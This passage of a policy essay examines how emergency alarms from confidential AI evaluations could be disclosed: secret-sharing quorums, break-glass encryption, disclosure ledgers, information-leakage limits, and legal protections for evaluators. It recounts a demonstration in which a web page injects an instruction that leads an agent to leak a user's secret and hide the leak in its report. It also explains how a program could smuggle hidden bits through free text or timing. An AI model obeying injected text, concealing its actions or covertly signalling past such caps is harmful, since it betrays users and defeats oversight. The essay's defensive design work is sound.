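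A menu of 16 codes cannot describe the flaw itself, so the enclave could also send the attack code, encrypted so that only A's safety staff and the maintainers can read it. Before the test, the policy would have to list the security contacts for widely used programs and their encryption keys. The attachment is a weak point because a few pages of code have plenty of room for a hidden message. That risk is tolerable when the recipient is a software project, but would be much less tolerable if the recipient were B.

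### A quorum of key holders

The institute's step requires the full transcript, so the enclave must save an encrypted copy before it wipes itself. It can then split the key among several holders so that only a quorum, a set number of them, can rebuild it.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. The enclave picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. A single point fits some line through every possible key, so one holder alone learns nothing about the key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. If the policy requires three holders, the enclave uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

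The choice of quorum matters a great deal. Suppose the holders are A, B, the evaluator, the institute and an independent expert, and each independently agrees to open the transcript in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms (these numbers are invented).

| Holders who must agree | Real emergencies opened | False alarms opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
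| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

A threshold of one of the five holders would let any holder force disclosure, and a threshold of five would let any holder block it. A threshold of three prevents both, but A and B won't behave like neutral holders. If A always refuses and B always agrees, the transcript opens when at least two of the other three agree, which happens in about 90% of real emergencies and 2.8% of false alarms. This is still a good result, but it depends entirely on those three being neutral.

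A more basic weakness is that key holders can meet in private, rebuild the key and read the transcript without A finding out. *Break-glass Encryption* (Scafuro, 2019) rejects shared keys for this reason. One remedy is to keep the whole key inside a second, long-running enclave, which would open the transcript only after receiving enough signed approvals from the holders, and would notify A when it did. However, whoever hosts this enclave could switch it off.

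### Delay and the right to object

Scafuro worked on a different emergency, in which someone stores encrypted files with a cloud company and then loses the key, or dies and their family needs the files. The person requesting the files can't use a secret to prove their identity, because the secret has been lost.

Scafuro's solution relies on the real owner's ability to object. The cloud company sends an alert to an address the owner registered beforehand and waits for a fixed time. An owner who still has her secrets can use them to refuse the request. If nobody objects, the company treats the silence as permission. Outsiders must be able to verify that nobody objected. Otherwise, the company could ignore an objection and claim none arrived, or the owner could stay quiet and later claim to have objected. Scafuro suggests recording the exchange through an email provider or a blockchain, a shared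 public record that no single party controls.

A and B can reuse the alert and the verifiable silence, but they shouldn't let an objection block disclosure permanently. Unlike the owner of the cloud files, who has no reason to refuse a genuine request, A has a strong reason to refuse a request for its transcript. A sensible compromise would be to send A's objection to the key holders, so that A could delay disclosure by at most 24 hours.

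An evaluator that wanted the transcript for bad reasons could also request it during a public holiday, hoping that nobody at A was reading email. Alerts should therefore go to several people at A, at least one of whom is always on duty.

The parties could also enforce the delay with encryption. Some schemes lock data so that opening it takes a long series of calculations that must be done one after another, so using more machines doesn't speed it up. Nobody could then open the transcript early, which protects A but also prevents faster disclosure if the emergency turns out to be worse than expected.

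### Break-glass encryption

Scafuro's full scheme takes its name from the "break-glass" procedures that let hospital staff open a record without the usual credentials. It lets a designated party open each encrypted file exactly once, with or without permission, but opening a file without permission leaves proof.

The owner gives the cloud company a small tamper-resistant device, the token, that holds her key. To open a file, the company sends the token a signed request. The token checks the company's signature but not whether the permission is valid, so the signed request can serve as evidence in a later dispute. The token decrypts the file, encrypts the result for the requester and marks the stored file as broken. The company learns nothing about the contents from a legitimate request.

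A dishonest company might hide the mark by showing the owner an older copy of the file. To prevent this, the token re-encrypts every file at regular intervals and adds the current time and the time of the first break. An older copy would carry an old time, so the owner would know something was wrong.

If the government institute held such a token for A's transcript, it could open the transcript within minutes of an alarm, without anyone's agreement, and A couldn't stop it. The hardware would guarantee that A found out, so this would be an open breach of a strict rule. But A would find out only after its secrets had been revealed.

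The threat of exposure deters only a holder that cares about its reputation. Scafuro has well-known storage companies in mind and says the scheme is unsuitable for an unknown server with no accountability. A national institute probably does care about its reputation, but B might decide that A's secrets were worth the embarrassment, particularly if B is a state. Scafuro also calls the construction "admittedly impractical" and offers it as proof that such a scheme can exist. Other fields that use break-glass access also have trouble with overuse.

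### Recording every disclosure

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a working system that records each disclosure before making it. It is designed for people who give private data to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using outside services. It has not been used to evaluate models.

CORDE keeps a user's data inside an enclave by default. Before releasing anything derived from the data, the program in the enclave must declare the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a ledger in a second enclave, and wait for the ledger to confirm the entry. The ledger numbers each user's entries and signs the latest number, so a user who retrieves them can tell if one is missing. Users also check beforehand that the first enclave is tied to the ledger they will later read, since the operator could otherwise keep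 two ledgers and show them one that omits disclosures.

In a demonstration with made-up data, a user told an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address and not mention it. The agent obeyed, then reported the opening hours without mentioning the leak. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the declaration showed the user exactly what the agent had sent and where.

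Shiina and colleagues ran 723 agent tasks with and without declarations. The average task took 154.34 seconds with declarations and 153.66 without, an increase of 0.44%. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, and one ledger could handle about 877 a second. All 13,402 outgoing requests they observed at the receiving end matched a declaration. When they deliberately made declarations fail, the corresponding data stayed inside. They regard these tests as evidence that the design works, not as a formal proof. CORDE used the same family of graphics chip that Trask and colleagues used for Gemini, so the hardware doesn't seem to be an obstacle.

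Speed hardly matters for an emergency channel that sends one message in every 15 runs. The failure test matters much more, because if nothing can leave without a declaration on the ledger, anyone who takes the ledger offline can block emergency messages. CORDE's operator can withhold the ledger, although it can't falsify entries unnoticed. The prototype spreads its ledger over three machines and keeps working if one fails, so A, B and the institute could each host one, and no single party could take the ledger offline.

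Two of CORDE's assumptions don't hold for A and B. First, Shiina and colleagues exclude data that combines several users' secrets, but a transcript contains both the evaluator's questions and the output of A's model. A would see the questions if it could read the exact contents of every declaration, so A and B could record a hash of the contents instead and let only the institute read the full text. Second, CORDE assumes that the operator avoids visible misbehaviour. An operator could, for instance, declare a message that only it can decrypt, which would look suspicious but reveal nothing. A rival might risk this, though a company with many customers probably wouldn't.

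### What one party can block or force

The table compares the designs when one party acts alone.

| Design | What one party can block | What one party can force | Does A find out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second schema | The host can switch off the enclave | Nothing beyond the agreed codes | Yes, if A is a recipient |
| Quorum, 3 of 5 | Nothing | Nothing | Not if the holders rebuild the key in private |
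| Delay with objection | A can veto, or only delay if key holders decide | The requester can obtain release if A misses the alert | Yes, before release |
| Break-glass token | The holder can decline to use it | The holder can open the transcript once | Yes, after release |
| Ledger of declarations | The ledger's operator can take it offline | Nothing that the approved program doesn't send | Yes, from the record |

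A and B can use more than one of these options. After the server attack, the second schema could send the code at the first alarm. A second enclave would hold the transcript, and A would have 24 hours to object before the institute received it. If A objected, three of the five key holders would have to approve the release. Every message would go into a ledger on three separately hosted machines. This combination would take more work to build than any pilot so far and give both sides more code to inspect. The second schema alone would provide much of the benefit for a small part of the work, so it is the obvious place to start.

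### What an alarm reveals

A will want to know how much the channel reveals. At the alarm rates assumed for the trigger, the program flags 6.7% of all runs, 1.8% correctly and 4.9% wrongly.

An event with probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits, which is the number of times you would have to halve 1 to reach p. A flag that fires conveys log₂(1/0.067), or about 3.9 bits. A silent one conveys log₂(1/0.933), or about 0.1. The average over many runs is

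0.067 × 3.9 + 0.933 × 0.1 ≈ 0.35 bits.

This is consistent with the earlier point that a field with two values carries at most one bit, because that limit applies to the average, and a rare value can carry much more information than the average. To use the whole bit for hidden messages, a dishonest program would have to raise the alarm in about half of all runs, and people would soon notice.

The menu of 16 codes limits the content of an alarm to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the flag fires at its usual rate, the flag and the menu together carry an average of at most 0.35 + 0.067 × 4, or about 0.6 bits per run. The routine biology result and score band can carry 3 bits.

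Free text has no such cap. Each word from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 10 bits, so a 26-word message could conceal a 256-bit encryption key. A program could convey another 10.5 bits by choosing the minute of the day at which the message is sent. That is far more than the menu allows, so the enclave should send its messages at fixed times.

Repeated tests can also disclose more information in total. Shiina and colleagues note that OpenAI's system limits the signal from each review but leaves open how much a series of reviews reveals. Twenty runs with the 16-code menu could convey about 80 bits if the program were dishonest.

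The number of bits in a message doesn't measure how valuable it is. "Cyber, severity 4" takes only 4 bits, but B could learn from it that A is ahead in an area B had thought was years away. The message could also be wrong, as most first alarms are, which is the main reason for alerting B at a later step than A's own staff.

### What silence reveals

Without an emergency channel, silence tells B nothing about dangers outside the schema. With a channel, a dangerous run stays silent only 10% of the time and a harmless one 95% of the time. Silence has become evidence of safety. If B hears about every alarm, silence lowers the chance of an emergency from 2% to

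(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%.

If B hears only about alarms that a second test confirms, as on the ladder above, silence lowers the chance to about 0.4%. B still learns something useful, and A doesn't have to explain each false alarm to a competitor.

Owners of harmless models have a reason to accept an emergency channel, because without one they can't show that their models pose no unexpected danger. Other owners are also under pressure to accept one, because B can count a refusal against A, just as it can when A refuses a schema field.

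How much silence should reassure B depends on how reliably the program detects emergencies. Suppose B believes that the program catches 90% of emergencies when it really catches 30%. The true chance of an emergency after silence is then about 1.5%, seven times what B thinks. For dangers that nobody anticipated, the detection rate could be close to zero, and silence would be almost no evidence of safety. If B relaxed its own precautions because no alarm had come, it could easily be worse off than with no channel. The policy should therefore state which dangers the program was built to detect and how well it detected planted examples.

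If B takes silence to mean that a run was safe, a host can make an unsafe run look safe by cutting the power before an alarm goes out. The enclave can prevent this by sending a signed message after every run, with "nothing to report" as one of the permitted values. A missing message then means that the run failed or that someone interfered, and B should treat the model as untested. Adding "nothing to report" increases the number of permitted messages from 16 to 17, and the cap from 4 bits to about 4.1.

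## When an evaluator discloses outside the policy

Developer A may refuse to put an emergency channel in the release policy, or it may host the enclave and switch it off before it sends an alarm. Either way, no alarm can get out unless a person has also seen the server attack. In many evaluations people do read the transcripts, as AVERI's staff did in the Gemini pilot. Suppose a researcher at the evaluator has read the attack, A's safety staff don't think it is serious, and her contract forbids her to tell anyone else. If she tells the software's maintainers or a government anyway, she makes a disclosure outside the policy, which is one the policy doesn't allow and the evaluator decides on alone.

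If A cut the power to stop an alarm, the evaluator could argue that A broke the agreement first. In common-law countries, a serious breach by one side can release the other from its remaining duties. But companies usually write confidentiality clauses that outlast the contract, so this argument may not help her much.

An evaluator who discloses outside the policy would be safer if the law itself made an exception for her. No court seems to have ruled on such an exception for an AI evaluation. The closest precedents come from psychiatry, legal practice and auditing, and apply only by analogy. The new AI laws deal mainly with developers and their employees.

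### The psychiatrist in W v Egdell

A patient known as W had shot seven people, killing five, and thrown home-made bombs from his car. A criminal court sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely. In 1987 he applied to a tribunal for conditional discharge, and his lawyers hired a psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, to report on him.

The report did not support W's case. W had described a long-standing interest in making bombs, which he called fireworks, and Egdell thought the hospital had overlooked it. W's lawyers withdrew the application and kept the report in their files. Egdell asked them to let the hospital see it, and they refused. He then sent the whole report to the hospital's acting medical director and pressed for a copy to go to the Home Office, the government department that controlled W's release. W sued him for breach of confidence and lost at trial and on appeal.

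In *W v. Egdell* (1989), the Court of Appeal weighed two public interests. The public is safer if officials know how dangerous a patient is, but it also benefits when people can speak frankly to professionals. The judges referred to an earlier case about doctors with AIDS, in which a judge had decided against disclosure because patients would stop coming forward if doctors informed on them. Evaluators similarly worry that owners might stop submitting models.

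The judges sided with Egdell because officials might otherwise have moved W towards release without knowing about the bombs. W's barrister had argued that disclosure was justified only if the risk was real, immediate and serious, and if disclosure would reduce it substantially, go no further than necessary and do more good than harm. He said W's release was too distant for the danger to be immediate. Lord Justice Bingham replied that a transfer out of the secure hospital seemed likely before long, and that Egdell "had to act when he did or not at all".

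The barrister also said Egdell should have sent only the crucial paragraph and his opinion. Bingham disagreed, because nobody can assess an expert's opinion without the facts behind it. This suggests that a researcher who warns a competent authority may include the evidence, which would disclose far more than the 16 codes on A and B's emergency menu can.

Egdell could tell only the people responsible for W's care and release. Bingham said that Egdell could not lawfully have sold the report to a newspaper, or discussed the case in an article, in his memoirs or with friends unless he hid W's identity. The judges also held that a court decides whether a disclosure was justified, although it gives weight to a professional's considered judgement. A researcher who relies on this case would therefore not know whether her disclosure was justified until after she had made it.

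An English court might well accept a private message to the software's maintainers or to the government's cybersecurity agency, but probably not a post on social media. The comparison is weakest on who the responsible authority is, because the Home Office already had legal power over W, whereas in most countries no official has similar power over an unreleased model. Another difference is that W had killed five people, while A's model hasn't hurt anyone.

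It also matters who hired the professional. Bingham gave the example of accountants who inspect a company's books for a possible buyer, with the company's consent, and may report to the buyer. A and B hired their evaluator together, so without a release policy it could presumably tell B what it found in A's model. But their policy lets B receive only three fields, so a court would have little reason to infer wider permission.

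### Permission to warn and a duty to warn

The Court of Appeal held that Egdell was entitled to disclose, but it didn't have to decide whether W's future victims could have sued him if he had stayed silent. The California Supreme Court decided a similar question in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. A court later held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which might mean warning them or calling the police.

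California later narrowed this duty. In 1980 its Supreme Court refused to extend it to a young offender's threat to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood, because no particular victim could be warned. A 1985 statute limited therapists' liability to serious threats of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A's attack could harm anyone who runs the vulnerable server software. The software's maintainers are easy to identify, but they are not the likely victims. A court that followed these limits therefore probably wouldn't find a duty to warn everyone who runs the software.

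Most American states permit lawyers to reveal a client's confidences to prevent serious harm. The American Bar Association's model rule allows disclosure to the extent reasonably necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The harm doesn't have to come from a crime or happen soon. The official comment gives the example of a client who has accidentally put toxic waste into a town's water supply. A few states, including Illinois and Florida, require lawyers to disclose.

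A rule like this would suit a case involving a biological weapon better than the server attack, which would mostly cause financial harm. The model rule allows lawyers to reveal information about financial harm only when the client has used the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud. If the software ran hospital equipment, the researcher would have a much better argument for disclosure.

Permission and duty also create very different incentives. Suppose an evaluator would lose $2 million in future contracts if it warned the maintainers and the danger wasn't real, and would lose nothing if it was right. With permission alone, silence is free, so an evaluator that cared only about money would never warn. Now suppose it had a duty to warn and would owe $50 million for staying silent about a real danger. If p is the probability that the danger is real, it would warn whenever

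50p > 2(1 − p),

which means p above 2/52, or about 4%. In the earlier example, a private warning to the maintainers was worth its cost only above about 17%, so this evaluator would warn much too readily. Damages of $10 million would set its threshold at 2/12, or about 17%, but courts normally base damages on the harm done.

A duty to warn may also drive people away. In *Doing Their Duty*, the economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states that introduced different kinds of duty-to-warn law at different times. He found that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%, and suggested that some patients avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, and that some therapists avoid dangerous patients. This is one study, and states differ in many ways that affect homicide rates, but it is some of the only evidence on whether people withdraw from a confidential relationship when the professional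 has to break confidentiality.

Permission seems the better starting point for AI evaluators. It protects a researcher who has good reason to speak, without punishing her for missing a danger in thousands of pages of transcripts.

### Trade secrets, wrongdoing and auditors

A would probably sue for breach of contract, but it could also claim that the transcript contained trade secrets. A US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), makes individuals immune from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity can cover a researcher who works for an outside evaluator, because it isn't limited to employees.

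It wouldn't cover a message to the software's maintainers, because they aren't officials. It also doesn't mention contract claims, although an American court can refuse to enforce a contract term if public policy clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it. She also has to suspect a violation of law, and a model that can write a dangerous attack doesn't necessarily break the law.

A recent lawsuit could make this last condition easier to meet. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The office says this testing created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. If careless testing can be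 unlawful, a researcher who reports it is reporting a suspected violation. Because the immunity depends on suspicion of a violation, the suit may help evaluators even before a court rules.

European law is broader. Under Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, courts must dismiss a trade-secret claim if the person disclosed the secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity and acted to protect the general public interest. They must also dismiss it if the disclosure protected a legitimate interest recognised by EU or national law. Anyone can use these exceptions, including an outside evaluator, and the recipient doesn't have to be an official. A court would have to decide whether warning the owners of vulnerable servers counts as a legitimate interest. The article also blocks only remedies under trade-secret law.

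The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned of through work, including employees and people who work under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A person who reasonably believes that a report is necessary to reveal a breach doesn't violate a confidentiality clause by making it. The directive also protects going public if the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act. This may be the best existing protection for a researcher in Europe, but even if A's model is dangerous, the directive helps her only if A has broken a rule, such as its duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

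Financial auditors have the clearest exception. Under Article 12 of EU Regulation 537/2014, the auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer must promptly report certain findings to the supervising authority, including a material breach of the laws governing the company's business or a material threat to its survival. Under the same article, an auditor who reports such a finding in good faith does not breach any contractual or legal restriction on disclosure.

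Article 7 adds a gentler procedure for suspected fraud and other irregularities. The auditor first asks the company to investigate, and goes to the authorities if it doesn't. The protection for good-faith reports also applies. An AI version of these two articles would resolve much of the researcher's difficulty. It would have to list dangerous capabilities as well as breaches of law, and would need an authority competent to receive the report.

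### What the AI laws cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and they define the term identically. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

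AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

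The server attack fits none of these, because it hasn't harmed anyone and the model deceived nobody. Even real break-ins may not count. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the Hugging Face attack may have fallen outside all three laws. Three of the four categories require harm that it didn't cause, and it is unclear whether it met every part of the fourth. They also point out that a state needs reports to find out how serious an incident was, so it makes little sense to require proof of seriousness first.

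When an incident qualifies, a developer in California has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours, and Illinois also has the 24-hour rule. Evaluators have no duty to report incidents.

In California and Illinois, an evaluator may report voluntarily through the same system developers use, because it is open to the public. The researcher therefore has somewhere to send a report, and California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law. But the state must review only developers' reports; it "may" review the public's. Being allowed to report also doesn't release the researcher from her contract with A.

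SB 53's whistleblower protections also don't cover the evaluator. They protect "covered employees", meaning a developer's employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employers must give them an anonymous way to report internally, send monthly updates to those who report, and send quarterly summaries to directors and officers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill.

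Leaving out evaluators was a choice, since SB 1047, the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees for this purpose. New York's RAISE Act doesn't appear to have whistleblower protections of its own. The state's general labour law protects some independent contractors, but only individuals who themselves work for the company, so it probably wouldn't cover an evaluator's employees.

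Illinois comes closest to covering outsiders. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the state's act as the first in the US to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, lets auditors see unredacted documents, but the developer can bind them to confidentiality and restrict their notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions and send the redacted copy to the state. These provisions don't give AI auditors the direct route to the authorities that European bank auditors have.

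The EU AI Act also puts the duty on developers. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious only if it leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents. Neither duty covers an alarming test result if no such harm has occurred yet.

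The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect employees and independent contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The protection would apply even if the company broke no law. Another bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models itself, so it could learn of dangers without a private evaluator breaking a promise of confidentiality.

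| Law | Does it protect an outside evaluator? | Would it cover the server attack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US trade-secret immunity | Yes, as an individual telling an official or lawyer | Only with a suspected violation of law |
| EU Trade Secrets Directive | Yes | Possibly, as a legitimate interest |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably | Only if A broke EU law |
| EU audit regulation | No, only financial auditors | No |
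| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | No | No |
| EU AI Act, incident duties | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Contractors, but perhaps not their employees | Yes, if A failed to respond properly |

The laws in this table offer an evaluator little protection. Most of the laws that protect outsiders cover only reports of wrongdoing, and those about dangerous AI usually don't apply until harm has occurred.

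### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from a developer's staff, so protections for those employees matter to evaluators too. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account. After a news site reported in September that OpenAI's model Astra used a new design that revealed less of its reasoning, OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help investigate the Hugging Face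 attack. He denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. The leaders also said the company keeps most employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that staff weren't approved to use Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

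All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

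Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He told the Journal that he had removed company secrets from a proposal before sending it to Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

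Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" in a letter of 29 October. The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them, and set a deadline of 13 November for a reply.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public accounts, because the alleged breach concerns information that OpenAI won't describe. None of the accounts involves an emergency disclosure. But the case shows a gap in SB 53, which protects covered employees who report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate colleague, but not those who report it to an outside evaluator. An employee who warned METR about a dangerous model would have to rely on the company's permission, and the two sides could later disagree about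 what that permission covered.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI says it encourages critical debate and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz argues that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage staff from sharing information with evaluators. If he is right, an evaluator embedded at the company may be less likely to hear about a danger.

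### Rivals in different countries

Suppose A is American, B is Chinese and the evaluator works in London. An English court might excuse the evaluator under *Egdell* for warning a responsible authority, but its decision wouldn't bind a court in the US or China. American trade-secret immunity covers confidential reports to federal, state and local officials, but not to British or Chinese officials. American law also makes it a crime to pass on a trade secret without authorisation, knowing it will benefit a foreign government. If B is closely tied to the Chinese state, telling B about A's model could be a crime as well as a breach of contract.

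Official secrecy is stricter still. A government might lend the evaluator classified questions about biological weapons, and the alarming transcript would then contain state secrets as well as A's. David Shayler, a former British intelligence officer, gave secret documents to a newspaper. In 2002 the House of Lords held that he had no public-interest defence under the Official Secrets Act and should have used official channels. A reason that excuses breaking a private confidence in Britain can therefore fail as a defence to a charge of disclosing official secrets.

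American export controls also cover some technology for developing software that breaks into computers. They exempt vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, so the researcher could probably send A's attack to the maintainers in another country. Sending it to B would be much riskier, because B has no role in the repair.

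Chinese rules from 2021 make a similar distinction. They forbid giving undisclosed information about a flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider, and require the provider to report the flaw to the government within two days. If the test had been run in China, the researcher could have told a foreign maintainer about the flaw but not a foreign AI institute. The Chinese government might then have learned of the flaw from the maintainer's report before anyone had repaired it. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval.

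A and B could agree to settle disputes by arbitration. More than 170 states have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. An arbitrator could decide that an emergency disclosure didn't breach the contract, or that the evaluator owes no damages. But an arbitrator can't protect the researcher from prosecution, and a national court may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. If A and B are states, neither can take the other to the International Court of Justice unless both have accepted its jurisdiction.

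The researcher's safest route is usually to tell an authority in her own country and let it decide whether to warn the other side. This works only if governments can share the information. Arnold and Llerena note that under Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission and member states can share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. They add that some American state laws restrict what states may share from developers' assessments of their internal models. Close allies can probably negotiate confidentiality agreements, but A's government would be far more reluctant to send the details to B's.

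Under a convention that states adopted in 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, a state must immediately warn other states if radioactive material from a nuclear accident may cross its borders and affect them. The duty covers military reactors, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. No AI treaty seems to create even this limited duty, so a government that learned of the server attack from the evaluator could lawfully keep the attack secret and use it.

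## Keeping emergency disclosure rare and accountable

If A and B's release policy includes an emergency channel that relies on someone's judgement rather than a fixed test, that person could declare an emergency for selfish reasons, such as to get A's transcripts.

Economists have studied similar exceptions, called escape clauses, in trade agreements and central banking. These clauses let a party suspend its obligations without breaking the agreement. Economists' models attach a penalty to using the clause, because a party that isn't facing an emergency will be less willing to accept it.

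### A price that separates honest from self-serving use

In an invented example, disclosure is worth 10 to an evaluator facing a real emergency, while a self-serving disclosure is worth between 0 and 4, with every value equally likely. If using the channel imposes a burden of 3, it deters the three quarters of self-serving disclosures worth less than that, but none of the disclosures made in real emergencies. A burden above 10 would deter both kinds entirely.

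The remaining quarter of temptations can still lead to more disclosures than real emergencies do. If temptations are 20 times as common as emergencies, evaluators make five self-serving disclosures for each honest one. A disclosure penalty between 4 and 10 would prevent all the self-serving disclosures and still let every honest evaluator disclose, at least if honest evaluators were always certain.

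Evaluators are seldom sure that a danger is real. With the error rates assumed earlier, the chance that it is real after one alarm is 27%. If a warning is worth 10 when the danger is real and 0 otherwise, it is worth 2.7 on average, so even a price of 3 would deter an honest evaluator from disclosing. The evaluator would wait for a second test, and by then the warning might come too late.

A refundable deposit works better. The evaluator puts down 3 and gets it back if the danger proves real. If the chance of real danger is 27%, the evaluator's expected loss is 0.73 × 3, or about 2.2, which is less than 2.7, so it warns. A self-serving evaluator that knows there is no danger expects to lose the full 3.

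An exception that carries a penalty for whoever uses it can also be useful when nobody uses it. In a 1992 model of central banking, a government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than it does. The government incurs a penalty if it dismisses the banker, so it won't do so over a small disagreement. In an extreme economic shock it would accept the penalty, and the banker gives way because of this. Similarly, if A expects the evaluator to accept the penalty for disclosing a working attack on server software, A has a good reason to call the software's maintainers first.

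Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, apply the idea to governments that have promised each other low tariffs. In each period, a government learns how strongly its own firms are pressing for protection. Let B be what it would gain by raising tariffs now, and k the price of the escape clause. The government has three options:

- If B is less than k, it keeps its promise.
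- If B is at least k and the price is tolerable, it pays k, raises tariffs for one period and then returns to the agreement.
- If B and k are both above a limit K, it abandons the agreement for good.

K is the price at which a government is indifferent between paying to stay and leaving forever. For an evaluator, leaving might mean telling a journalist or refusing further work. Using the channel therefore has to be less burdensome for the evaluator than going around it. K also falls when a government cares less about future cooperation, so an evaluator on its last contract with A might accept only a low price.

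Rosendorff and Milner predict that people will use an exception more when the penalty for using it is lighter. Under the world trade rules they describe, a country that uses the main escape clause has to compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. A country can avoid this by accusing the exporters of dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. Countries had invoked the antidumping clause more than 2,000 times since 1970. The United States, one of the heaviest users of such clauses, opened only 92 cases under its own escape-clause law between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries obtained relief. The counts cover different places and years, so they support the prediction only loosely. Still, if A and B write two exceptions into their policy, they should expect people to claim the one with the lighter penalty in doubtful cases.

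### What an evaluator could pay

Nobody seems to have published a schedule of penalties for misusing an emergency channel in AI evaluations. The obvious candidates are losing access, forfeiting a deposit and having to give a public justification.

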